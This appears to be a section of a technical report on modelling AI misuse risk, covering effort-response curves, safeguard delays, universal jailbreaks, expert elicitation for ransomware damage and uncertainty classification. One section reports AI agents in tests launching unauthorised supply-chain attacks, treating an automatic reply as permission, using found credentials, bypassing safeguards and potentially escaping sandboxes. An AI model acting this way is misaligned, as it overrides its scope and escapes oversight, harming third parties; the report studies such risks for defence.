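The longest 10% of campaigns account for about 41% of the successes without safeguards and 42% with them. A modeller who uses only the average campaign length, 42 days, will therefore underestimate the success rate without safeguards, getting about 2.3% instead of the 2.9% given by the full distribution. Modellers need more research on how long the most persistent attackers keep going than on how long typical attackers do.

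### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk.

1. *A campaign can succeed only if it lasts at least two weeks.* This is plausible for harms that require months in a laboratory. It is false for many cyberattacks: GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network took 15.4 hours. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. The formula for R works for campaigns of any length, so a modeller can drop the two-week minimum, provided *a* and f_T include the short campaigns too.

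2. *The number of campaigns a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.* The even spread makes no difference to the yearly total. The fixed number does, because an AI assistant may attract people who would never have tried without one. If the protected assistant raised the number of campaigns from 50 to 80, the uplift in the invented case would be 0.79 successes a year instead of 0.44. Attackers may also spend longer when success becomes likelier, which would change f_T.

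3. *Campaigns are independent.* The expected number of successes doesn't depend on this. Fifty campaigns with an average success probability of 1.18% produce 0.59 successes on average, however closely they are linked. Independence matters for how successes are spread over the years. If campaigns are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 45%. If all the novices rely on the same way past the safeguards, the successes bunch together in the years when it works. More years then pass without any, and the bad years are worse.

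4. *The AI assistant affects risk only through the time that a campaign takes.* Murray and colleagues' four factors include damage per success, which AI can also raise. Because D is the same in all three situations, the model of Clymer and colleagues leaves this out. A modeller can correct it by giving each situation its own D. Savings of money are harder to include. An assistant that replaces a paid consultant may not speed up the work at all, but it could bring a project within reach of someone with $30,000.

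5. *Novices make the same requests as they would to an unprotected model, in the same order, and just take longer.* Most real people would adapt. When the assistant refuses a question, they can look for the answer elsewhere, skip it or switch to an open-weight model. All of these can cost less time than getting past the refusal, so equation 4 may overstate the protection. It can even give impossible results. If safeguards cost two days for every day of work, a 60-day campaign contains 20 days of work and succeeds 0.4% of the time, less often than the 0.5% for novices with no AI. A sensible novice would ignore the assistant at that point. The modeller should therefore never let p_post(t) fall below p_none(t), a floor that the equation doesn't contain.

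6. *Novices want a fixed number of requests fulfilled each day and gain little from more.* In laboratory work, where experiments fill most of the day, this may be nearly true. It is false for an attacker whose software sends requests around the clock. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number at an upper bound, to be conservative. In equation 4 that has the opposite effect if p_pre stays the same, because more requests per day mean more time lost to safeguards per day of work. Suppose the half-day delay in the invented case comes from three requests a day that cost a sixth of a day each. If novices really need only one request a day, a 60-day campaign contains about 51 days of work, not 40. A high number is cautious only in the red-team test, where it lets members fulfil more requests before the developer repairs the weakness they have found.

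Several of these problems are easy to correct. The fifth is the most serious, because an attacker's alternatives keep improving. If open-weight models can do most of the attacker's work, p_none should describe a novice who has those models rather than one with only books and a search engine.

### One-time delays and unequal delays

E(r) can have very different shapes. In the invented example, every day of work requires another half-day of effort from the novice. But a universal jailbreak works for almost any request, so an attacker who has found one needs little extra effort for later requests.

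AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time AISI's experts needed to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, in two models from 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes for one model and over 7 hours for the other, which was released six months later. For specialists this skilled, even the longer time is about one working day out of a campaign of a month or more, so it hardly moves the curve. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The same safeguards can therefore shift one attacker type's curve by a day and another's by weeks, which is a strong reason not to use one E(r) for everyone.

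A one-time delay also protects less against persistent attackers. Suppose the novices in the invented case lose ten days at the start and nothing afterwards. A 30-day campaign still contains 20 days of work, as before, but a 60-day campaign now contains 50 and a 90-day campaign contains 80. If the unprotected curve is straight between the known points, the average success probability is about 1.9%, which gives nearly one success a year instead of 0.59.

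Differences between novices have a similar effect. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, since one person may stumble on a jailbreak in an online forum while another never finds any. Suppose half the novices lose no time and the other half lose a full day for every day of work. The average delay is still half a day per day of work, but the average success probability is between 1.65% and 1.94%, depending on the shape of the curve between the known points. The lucky half gains more than the unlucky half loses, again because the curve gets steeper. A modeller should calculate the success probability for each red-team member's delay and then average the results, rather than average the delays first.

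### When safeguards suddenly fail

Safeguards may also work well at release but fail later, once many users have had time to look for weaknesses and someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by starting campaigns at random times, choosing a day on which the safeguards stop working altogether, and tracking the yearly rate of harm before and after that day. They average the results of many simulations.

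In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's threshold after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing that risk is heading over the threshold, so they conclude that one month is short enough. But that month starts only when the developer notices the problem, which leaves the developer about two months to notice it. This is why they want the red team to keep working, and to watch forums and black markets, for as long as the model is in use.

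The simulation needs three more assumptions. The first is that the assistant behaves like the unprotected model once the safeguards fail. The second is that a novice's progress from then on depends only on the assistant in use and the chance of success reached so far. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many campaigns start, or when.

The assumption about progress allows the computer to handle campaigns that are already under way when safeguards fail. Take a 60-day campaign in the invented case whose safeguards fail on day 30. By then the novice has done 20 days of work and reached a success probability of 0.4%. The computer finds the point with the same probability on the unprotected curve, which is at 20 days, and follows that curve for the remaining 30 days. The campaign ends at 50 days of work, where straight lines between the known points again give the success probability,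 about 3.5%. The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix then seems to add the early 0.4% to the 3.5%, which already includes it. If the real program does the same, it slightly overstates the risk after a failure.

The same method shows how quickly the invented case would deteriorate. If each success comes at the end of its campaign, the yearly rates are:

| Days since the safeguards failed | Successes a year at the current rate |
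|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 1.07 |
| 60 | 1.33 |
| 90 | 1.45 |

With a threshold of one success a year, the developer would have about 26 days from the failure. Even if it notices at once, that is less than the month it has allowed itself. The three months in the published example therefore depend on the inputs, especially how long campaigns last and how far below the threshold the risk starts. Attacks that take hours leave practically no delay. Anyone who wants to rely on a grace period would need to run the simulation with their own figures.

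A published jailbreak would probably also change the number of campaigns. If twice as many novices started campaigns from the day of the failure, the extra 30-day campaigns would begin to end on day 30 and raise the rate at that point from 1.07 to 1.42. Assuming that safeguards fail completely is more cautious, since a damaged safeguard usually still slows an attacker down.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

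An AI agent can also carry out an attack that nobody asked for. The risk model then has no human attackers to count and no human motive to estimate. The number of runs takes the place of the number of campaigns, and the model's propensity, its tendency to act harmfully when it has the opportunity, takes the place of motive:

expected harmful events = number of runs × probability that the agent starts an attack × probability that the attack succeeds once started

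The effort-response curve belongs in the last factor. Effort is the time and tokens the agent has left when it starts the attack, so the people who deploy the agent set the limit, often without considering that it also limits an attack.

In September 2026 AISI published a measurement of propensity. It gave OpenAI's models a security test inside a simulation and recorded whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people build on or install) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

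Strictly, a completed attack requires both the tendency to start and the ability to finish, so a modeller who enters the 29.2% as the probability of starting and then multiplies it by a success rate counts failure twice. But according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, other AI models simulated the responses to the agent's actions, so the results are poor evidence of whether an attack would work on real software and mainly measure propensity. GPT-5.5's result of zero doesn't show that it couldn't carry out such an attack. Capability tests instead instruct the model to attack and record whether it succeeds. On AISI's hardened network, where attacking was the task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

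Propensity also depends heavily on the circumstances. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. The models may have noticed that the environment was simulated, which could have made them either more careful or less. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor who said no might have stopped some of those attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, complete attacks on outside targets still happened occasionally.

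A different test ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, citing its own large simulation. Socket reports that this simulation produced 34 serious warnings about GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks, or 0.06%, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's examples include an agent reading workplace messages with a login credential it had found, and an agent bypassing a safeguard on a live system. Both results can be right, because one model may behave better than another in everyday office work and worse in a security test with tempting targets nearby.

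A risk model therefore needs a separate propensity for each kind of setting, multiplied by the number of runs in that setting. At the simulated rates, a million everyday tasks would produce about 630 serious warnings, and a thousand runs like AISI's would produce about 290 supply-chain attacks. A modeller can't add the two numbers, because the warnings cover many kinds of misconduct, most presumably less harmful than a supply-chain attack.

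Harmful behaviour can also turn up in a small number of runs. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models, and AISI had given them internet access so that they could work as a capable human attacker would.

Equation 4 is of little use for agents, because the safeguards that matter here mostly don't work by making an attacker give up. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from outside systems, either holds or fails, and a monitor either stops the run in time or doesn't. The modeller can enter each safeguard as the probability that an attack gets through, measured while the agent is actually trying to get past it. These probabilities must be measured again for each model, since AISI warns that both safeguards could become less reliable as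 models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.

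## Turning test results into real-world success probabilities

A risk model needs each attacker type's chance of success against real targets, but evaluators mostly measure success on test targets. *LLM cyber evaluations don't capture real-world risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) was an early statement of this problem. A capability score leaves out how attackers behave and how an attack leads to harm. A modeller can try to estimate real-world success by asking experts what the test results imply, or by watching people attempt a realistic task with and without AI.

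### What a test leaves out

Most cyber tests have no defenders, but in a real attack, detection can keep the chance of success low at any budget, as shown earlier. A hacking challenge also guarantees that a flaw exists and defines success exactly, while a real attacker has to work out which systems are weak and which data are worth stealing. Tests often confirm a right answer at once, but a ransomware group may wait days to learn whether the victim will pay. Computer tests also can't include physical steps such as growing cells in a laboratory.

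Some differences between tests and real attacks favour the attacker. A criminal can skip a difficult company and try an easier one, and a skilled person can take over when the model gets stuck. The real-world success rate can therefore be higher than the test score.

The right correction to a test score depends on whether a difference between the test and the real target makes the attack take more effort or makes it impossible. A single percentage discount can't represent both cases. AISI's illustrative model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If a real target takes five times the effort, the success rate at 50 million tokens falls to about 17.5%, the same as at 10 million in the test. Using 250 million tokens brings it back to 30%. If instead half of all real targets have defences that always stop the attack, the success rate at 50 million tokens is 15%,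 and no number of tokens can raise it above 50%.

Some attackers won't use the AI system at all. If a share u of campaigns uses it effectively, the average success probability at effort e is

u × s_AI(e) + (1 − u) × s_none(e)

People who use the system badly fall somewhere in between, or below both curves if they trust wrong answers.

### Nine attacks and a question for experts

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to use expert judgement to turn test results into real-world success probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies the organisation's risk modelling method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

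| Attacker level | Attack | Typical target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect an invoice payment | Smaller companies, regional banks |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Clinics, law firms, schools |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal logins and sell them | Smaller companies |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Companies with 75 to 250 employees |
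| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Regional electricity supplier |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Multi-state electricity supplier |
| OC5 | Espionage | Large weapons manufacturer |

For each scenario, they first estimated the four factors in their damage formula for attackers who get no real help from AI. They used incident reports, police information and data from security companies, and one expert reviewed each model. To estimate the probability of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as gaining administrator rights. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds.

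They then asked experts, in effect, how likely this type of attacker is to complete this step against this target with an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, and asked similar questions about the other factors. The difficulty levels come from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is the set of hacking challenges described earlier, and they ranked its tasks by the fastest human team's time. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no reliable difficulty ranking, so they had an AI model rank its tasks and an expert check part of the ranking.

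Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and all nine assessed the scenario of ransomware against smaller companies. In the first round, each expert worked alone and gave four numbers per question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and gave a second and final set of estimates. Each expert had to provide 50 sets of numbers, one for each combination of ten factors and five difficulty levels.

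For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of human experts. The model produced a single round of estimates in the roles of five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked all the estimates for implausible values. Murray and colleagues also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

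### Combining the answers

A computer fits a distribution to each answer. It uses the Beta distribution for probabilities and the related PERT distribution, defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, for counts and dollar amounts. Each simulation run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. The results of many runs form a distribution of expected yearly damage.

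Drawing every factor from the same expert preserves one kind of link between them, since an expert who expects many attackers may also expect high damage. The steps of an attack are also linked, because each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. Otherwise, the model treats the factors as independent for any given expert and level of AI capability.

In an invented example, either 10 or 30 groups each run one campaign, and each campaign has either a 5% or a 15% chance of success, with even odds in both cases. If the number of groups and the chance of success are independent, the average is 2 successes. If the higher values always occur together, the average is 2.5, and the probability of the worst combination, 30 groups with a 15% chance each, rises from 25% to 50%. An AI system that turns out more useful than expected would plausibly raise both the number of groups and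 their chance of success, so assuming independence probably makes the estimated damage too low and its range too narrow.

### Ransomware against smaller companies

Murray and colleagues estimate that ten groups carry out this kind of attack. They start with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger operators, and assume that 200 of these are OC3 groups of about ten people. They then narrow the 200 down by target, by method of extortion and by way of breaking in:

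200 × 40% × 40% × 29% ≈ 9, rounded to 10

The 29% is the share of ransomware incidents that began with a software flaw, not the share of groups that exploit such flaws. The 90% range is wide, from 1 to 40 groups.

They calculate that each group runs 150 campaigns a year based on working hours, 350 based on past successes and 400 based on the income a group needs. They settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of campaigns succeed, but the probabilities they give for the individual steps multiply to 6.4%. Using 6.4% raises those two figures to about 550 and 625, both above the range.

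A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The estimate without AI is therefore

10 groups × 200 campaigns × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The next table adds the simulated experts' most likely values for the best AI of late 2025 and for an AI that can solve the hardest selected tasks. The bottom row is the product of these values, calculated with the unrounded $815,000, so its first figure is slightly above $102 million.

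| Factor | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Solves hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Campaigns per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
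| **Success per campaign** | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Product** | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

The experts didn't re-estimate the other four steps because they meet the 85% cutoff mentioned earlier, so those steps stay at 59%. With these values, late-2025 AI multiplies the damage by about 2.4 and the strongest AI by about 5.3.

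In the full simulation, 90% of the results lie between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year with late-2025 AI, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion with the strongest AI. The two distributions peak at $103 million and $196 million. These peaks are lower than the products in the table because, with skewed distributions, the most likely value of a product can be far below the product of the most likely values. Comparing the $103 million peak with the $102 million estimate without AI would therefore wrongly suggest that AI made no difference.

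The nine human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. A few very high estimates also pulled up the human average. Murray and colleagues haven't validated either set of estimates against incident data, so nobody knows which is more accurate.

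The workshop revealed reasons for the disagreement. Some experts thought AI would create few new ransomware groups because the hardest part of starting one is gaining other criminals' trust. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. The experts also disagreed about whether skill at hacking challenges indicates any skill at negotiating a ransom. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the value without it, possibly because the expert overlooked the baseline.

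Placing a real AI system on the difficulty scale adds another error. The best BountyBench result at the time came from an OpenAI coding agent that had three tries at each task and solved five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the risk model treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones.

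The late-2025 column is also out of date. The simulated experts assumed an AI system that could solve roughly the easier half of Cybench, but by July 2026 several models had solved most of the benchmark in tests by Kassianik and colleagues.

### Results across the nine scenarios

With late-2025 AI, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. It fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage. The simulated experts attributed these drops partly to AI tools, which they argued would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause, which is that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for attackers without AI.

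The mean of a PERT distribution shows how this lowers the estimate:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest, most likely and highest values without AI are 1, 10 and 40, the mean is 13.5. If the expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 5–15, the mean falls to 10, a drop of 26%. The same change in three factors would cut estimated damage by 59%, even though the expert's most likely values stayed the same.

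The main factor behind the changes varied by scenario, but it was never the number of campaigns per attacker. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers can still help identify which inputs need better data, which for the ransomware model are probably the number of groups and the number of campaigns.

### Where effort drops out

In the ransomware model, ten inputs depend on AI capability: the number of groups, the number of campaigns, five attack steps, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. The model keeps the company's defences fixed and assumes that every attacker uses the AI system fully and that no safeguard hinders them.

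The model also has no effort axis within a campaign. An effort-response curve needs both the likelihood and the cost of each step, but Murray and colleagues explain in their methodology paper that they put more weight on likelihood because it may be the more universal measure across different kinds of risk. Google DeepMind's proposal, by Rodriguez and colleagues, starts from costs instead.

Effort does appear in the calculation of how many campaigns a group has time for. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all campaigns fail after one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. They use this simple version of the effort distribution f(e) only to count campaigns, so the 60% chance of getting into the network doesn't depend on how many days the group spends trying.

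The experts may therefore count the same benefit twice. Suppose AI halves the work in each campaign. A group that had time for 150 campaigns a year could run 300 at the old success rate of 6.4%, which gives about 19 successes instead of 9.6. Or it could still run 150 and use the spare time for more attempts at each company, which would raise the success rate. It can't spend the same hours on both, but the experts estimate the number of campaigns and the success probabilities separately, and the method doesn't stop them from counting the saved time in both estimates.

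A modeller can fix this by asking for a step's success probability at several amounts of work, such as one, five and twenty person-days, and calculating the number of campaigns from the group's total hours. Asking about three amounts would triple the questions about that step, so this is probably practical only for the steps where attackers fail most often. In the ransomware model, those steps are getting into the network and running malicious code.

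If a step already has a measured curve, the experts have an easier job. They can estimate how many times more effort a real target takes than the test did, and what share of real targets is out of reach at any budget.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A controlled trial can replace some of this guesswork. In a randomised biology trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Because people did the work themselves, the results account for physical steps and for people using the AI system poorly, both of which benchmarks leave out.

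The percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 1.4% to 12.8% for the group with language models and 2.2% to 14.7% for the group without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial doesn't rule out that language models made a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, it would have needed about 320 people in each group.

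Hong and colleagues also estimated that language models made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, meaning no effect, and they chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. Small gains per task could still compound. If success on each of three consecutive tasks became 1.4 times as likely, completing all three would be 2.7 times as likely, which is just inside the range of 0.2 to 2.8.

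The trial provides one point on each of two effort-response curves, with and without language models, at a single level of effort. It can't show whether the curves separate at higher levels of effort. Hypothetically, both groups could have a 6% success rate when the trial ends, but reach 30% and 10% after another six months of work. That would matter because the most persistent novices can account for a large share of the risk, as in the earlier example.

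The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result is also not an estimate for current ones. It does indicate that a completion rate much above 13% is unlikely for those models at that level of effort. Both kinds of capability flag would have been wrong for these novices, because nine completed the sequence and 144 didn't.

### Many narrow questions or one direct question

Trials are expensive, and nobody can run one for some attacks, such as top-level state espionage, an example from Murray and colleagues. Modellers will therefore still need expert estimates, and there is a dispute about what to ask the experts. The organisers could describe the AI system and ask how much damage it would cause in a year, instead of asking 50 narrow questions.

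Supporters of narrow questions say that experts find them easier to answer and that reviewers can check each answer. If two experts disagree about the chance of gaining administrator rights, reviewers can use the model to see how much that changes the total. But two experts who both answer "$500 million" to a direct question may be imagining quite different criminals and victims. Some evidence also suggests that breaking a question down improves estimates. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites three supporting studies, but they date from 1988 to 1996, long before language models could assist attacks.

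Critics object that the organisers, not the experts, choose the formula that combines the answers. Experts may agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total because some expect something the formula leaves out, such as defenders reacting or a profitable attack attracting many more criminals. Multiplying the narrow answers hides this disagreement, which asking directly about the total would reveal. Critics also argue that benchmark scores convey much less about a new AI system than a detailed description would.

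Supporters of narrow questions reply that experts may disagree about the total only because they interpreted the question differently, which narrow questions help prevent. They concede that varied interpretations might be useful, since the average would then cover more of what could happen. The dispute depends largely on whether most of the uncertainty lies in the individual factors or in how they combine. For cyberattacks, the critics are probably right that much of it lies in how the factors combine, because both attackers and defenders adapt.

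A direct estimate of total damage doesn't show which step limits the attacker, or how success changes with effort. It makes sense to ask the same experts for the direct estimate first and then about steps and effort, so that the narrower answers don't influence the direct estimate. SaferAI's researchers would like to combine the two approaches but have lacked the time and money.

If an expert's narrow answers multiply to $250 million but their direct estimate is $1 billion, the organisers can ask what explains the fourfold gap. Perhaps the expert expects groups to use one newly found flaw against hundreds of companies in the same week. The organisers can then add that possibility to the model and ask the other experts how likely it is.

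## Deciding which parts are chance and which are ignorance

An expert may put a ransomware group's chance of success at 10% but say it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%. Part of that range may come from differences between companies, which average out over many campaigns. Another part may come from doubt about how useful the AI system is, which doesn't average out because a system that turns out better than expected is better for every group that uses it. A modeller has to separate the two parts before adding up campaigns.

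### Twenty attackers

Suppose twenty attackers run one campaign each, with an average success probability of 10%. The expected number of successes is two. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Now suppose the 10% reflects uncertainty about the AI system they all use. There is a 10% chance that it enables all twenty to succeed, and otherwise none does. The expected number of successes is still two, but the chance of at least one is only 10%. The middle row of the table shows a mixed case.

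| Source of the 10% | Expected successes | At least one | Five or more | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attacker has an independent 10% chance | 2 | 88% | 4% | almost 0 |
| Even odds that the system gives each attacker a 20% chance or none | 2 | 49% | 19% | almost 0 |
| 10% chance that the system enables everyone | 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A risk model that reports only expected damage gives the same result for all of these rows. But an emergency team that can cope with four incidents a year needs to know the chance of five or more, which is highest in the mixed case.

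The first attacker's result also affects the second attacker's chance of success differently in each row. If the first attacker fails, the second one's chance stays at 10% in the top row, falls to 8.9% in the middle row and falls to zero in the bottom row. If the first attacker succeeds, the second one's chance is 10%, 20% and 100%, respectively. A single realistic test before release would therefore show whether all attackers would succeed or none would in the bottom row, while no amount of testing would show which attackers will succeed in the top row.

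Ignorance about a widely used model affects the risk estimate for every attacker who uses it. Touzet and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to be ignorance rather than chance, because there is little historical data, outsiders know less than developers, and even developers can barely explain how a model's internal workings produce its capabilities.

The modeller also has to decide which attackers each uncertainty applies to. If ten of the twenty attackers use one AI system and ten use another, and each system has an independent 10% chance of enabling its users, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 19%. Independence is probably too strong an assumption for systems that companies build with similar methods, so the true figure would lie between 10% and 19%.

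### Two tests

You can sort most parts of an effort-response curve into chance and ignorance with two tests. By the repetition test, a part is chance rather than ignorance if it would still vary from one repetition to the next even if you knew everything that stays fixed. By the evidence test, it is ignorance rather than chance if more evidence would narrow it.

*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) points out that evidence can improve the estimate of a probability without making the outcome depend less on chance. Ten thousand runs can establish a success rate of 1.7% quite precisely, but the next run could still succeed or fail.

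| Part of the curve | Varies between repetitions? | Would evidence narrow it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of one run | Yes, because the agent's choices are partly random | No | Chance |
| Differences between targets | Yes, if each campaign picks a new target | Not across many targets, but yes for one named target | Chance for a population, ignorance for a named target |
| Differences between attackers of one type | Yes, from group to group | Not the differences, but yes for how common each kind of group is | Chance, with ignorance about the mix |
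| Fitted parameters, such as α and β | No | Yes, with more tasks and attempts | Ignorance |
| Untried elicitation | No | Yes, by trying more methods | Ignorance |
| Gap between tests and reality | The average gap doesn't, but the gap at each target does | Yes for the average gap | Mostly ignorance |
| Form of the curve | No | Yes, with larger budgets | Ignorance |

The error bar on a fitted parameter is a form of ignorance, though people often mistake it for chance because it comes from random samples. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classifies the error bar on an estimated rate, which shrinks with more data, as epistemic because it concerns the estimate and not the randomness of each event. This uncertainty can have a large effect on an effort-response curve. Suppose the average success rate per attempt is known to be 5%, but α could be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. After 100 attempts at the same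 task, the average chance of success is 34%, 49% or 66%. Only one of these figures is correct, and it applies to every attacker in the model.

Untried elicitation methods differ from the other sources of ignorance because they can only raise the best achievable curve, since an attacker can ignore a method that doesn't help. They may also create a difference between attackers at first, because a group that finds a better method has it to itself until someone publishes it. After that, the method raises everyone's curve.

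The gap between tests and reality involves both ignorance and chance. Real targets may take five times the effort of test targets on average, but nobody knows whether the right factor is two or twenty, and that uncertainty applies to all campaigns. Some companies will also be harder than average and some easier, so the factor will vary by chance between campaigns. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, note that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact in engineering too. An expert who gives a single range for the gap has mixed them, so the organisers should ask separately for the average factor and the spread around it.

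### A probability for each frequency

Statisticians have long argued about whether a probability describes the world or somebody's knowledge of it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought both camps were right but were using one word for two ideas. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, even if the trials happen only in a thought experiment, and "probability" for how confident someone is. To define the scale of confidence, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means you are as confident as you would be that a coupon you draw blindfolded has a number no higher than 632.

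They then asked two questions about a coin. What is the probability of heads on the next toss? And in 10,000 tosses, what share will be heads? A single number answers the question about the next toss. The answer to the question about 10,000 tosses is a distribution over possible shares, because nobody knows whether the coin is fair. If f(φ) is the density of that distribution at share φ, the probability of heads on the next toss is its mean:

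∫ φ f(φ) dφ

You can calculate the single number from the distribution, but different distributions can give the same number, so you can't work backwards from it. The twenty attackers, for example, could have three different futures with the same 10%.

In these terms, an effort-response curve is a set of frequencies, one for each level of effort. Each frequency is the share of campaigns that would succeed if attackers of one type ran a vast number of them at that level. A probability distribution over whole curves represents the analyst's ignorance. Kaplan and Garrick's diagrams show this distribution as a family of curves labelled with confidence levels. The analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the value on the 90% curve.

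Averaging the family into one curve doesn't change the expected number of successes. But if the modeller then treats campaigns as independent, the result is the top row of the table of twenty attackers when it should be the bottom row. To avoid this error, the modeller has to pick one curve from the family, apply it to every attacker to whom the same ignorance applies, and repeat with other curves, as a simulation with two loops does.

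Kaplan and Garrick also included an "other" category for scenarios that nobody had thought of, and treated the absence of such scenarios so far as evidence about their frequency. A modeller can treat untried elicitation methods similarly. If evaluators have tried ten methods on a model and the last six added nothing, a large gain from the eleventh is less likely than if every method had helped. This evidence is weak, since the evaluators may have started with the most promising methods or may all have overlooked the same approach, but using it is better than assuming that the eleventh method adds nothing.

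### The label depends on the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the model and its purpose. A die roll is random in almost every model, but *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* notes that someone with enough microscopic detail could predict it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) goes further and argues that the distinction is unambiguous only within a stated model.

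The earlier example of an attacker whose tools work on half of all days shows how uncertainty classed as chance can be reclassed as ignorance. A modeller who knows nothing about the tools would put the chance of success at 5% per attempt. One who notices the pattern can add the state of the tools to the model, then use a short trial on any given day to find out whether the chance is 10% or zero. Part of what the first modeller treated as chance is now ignorance, which the trial removes.

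The label matters because treating a fixed fact as chance spreads it evenly over the attackers and makes the worst years look rarer than they are. But a modeller doesn't have to settle every doubtful case. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, set out to check whether the conclusions of a nuclear safety analysis changed when they moved inputs from one category to the other. The same check works here. If the decision is the same under both labels, the modeller can choose either and say so.

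### One distribution with two meanings

The hardest part to classify is the spread of p, the success probability per attempt. The distribution used earlier, Beta(0.2, 3.8), may describe real differences between targets or doubt about a single p that all targets share. Either way, the chance of success against one target is 5% with one attempt and 49% with 100.

The two meanings separate when attackers try several targets. The table assumes twenty targets.

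| What the Beta distribution describes | One attempt each: expected successes | One attempt each: at least one | 100 attempts each: expected targets breached | 100 attempts each: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences between targets | 1 | 64% | about 10 | almost 100% |
| Doubt about one shared p | 1 | 32% | about 10 | 72% |

If all targets share one p, one attempt at each of twenty targets is equivalent to twenty attempts at one target, and the Beta formula gives 32%. If p differs between targets, the formula applies to each target separately, and their successes are independent.

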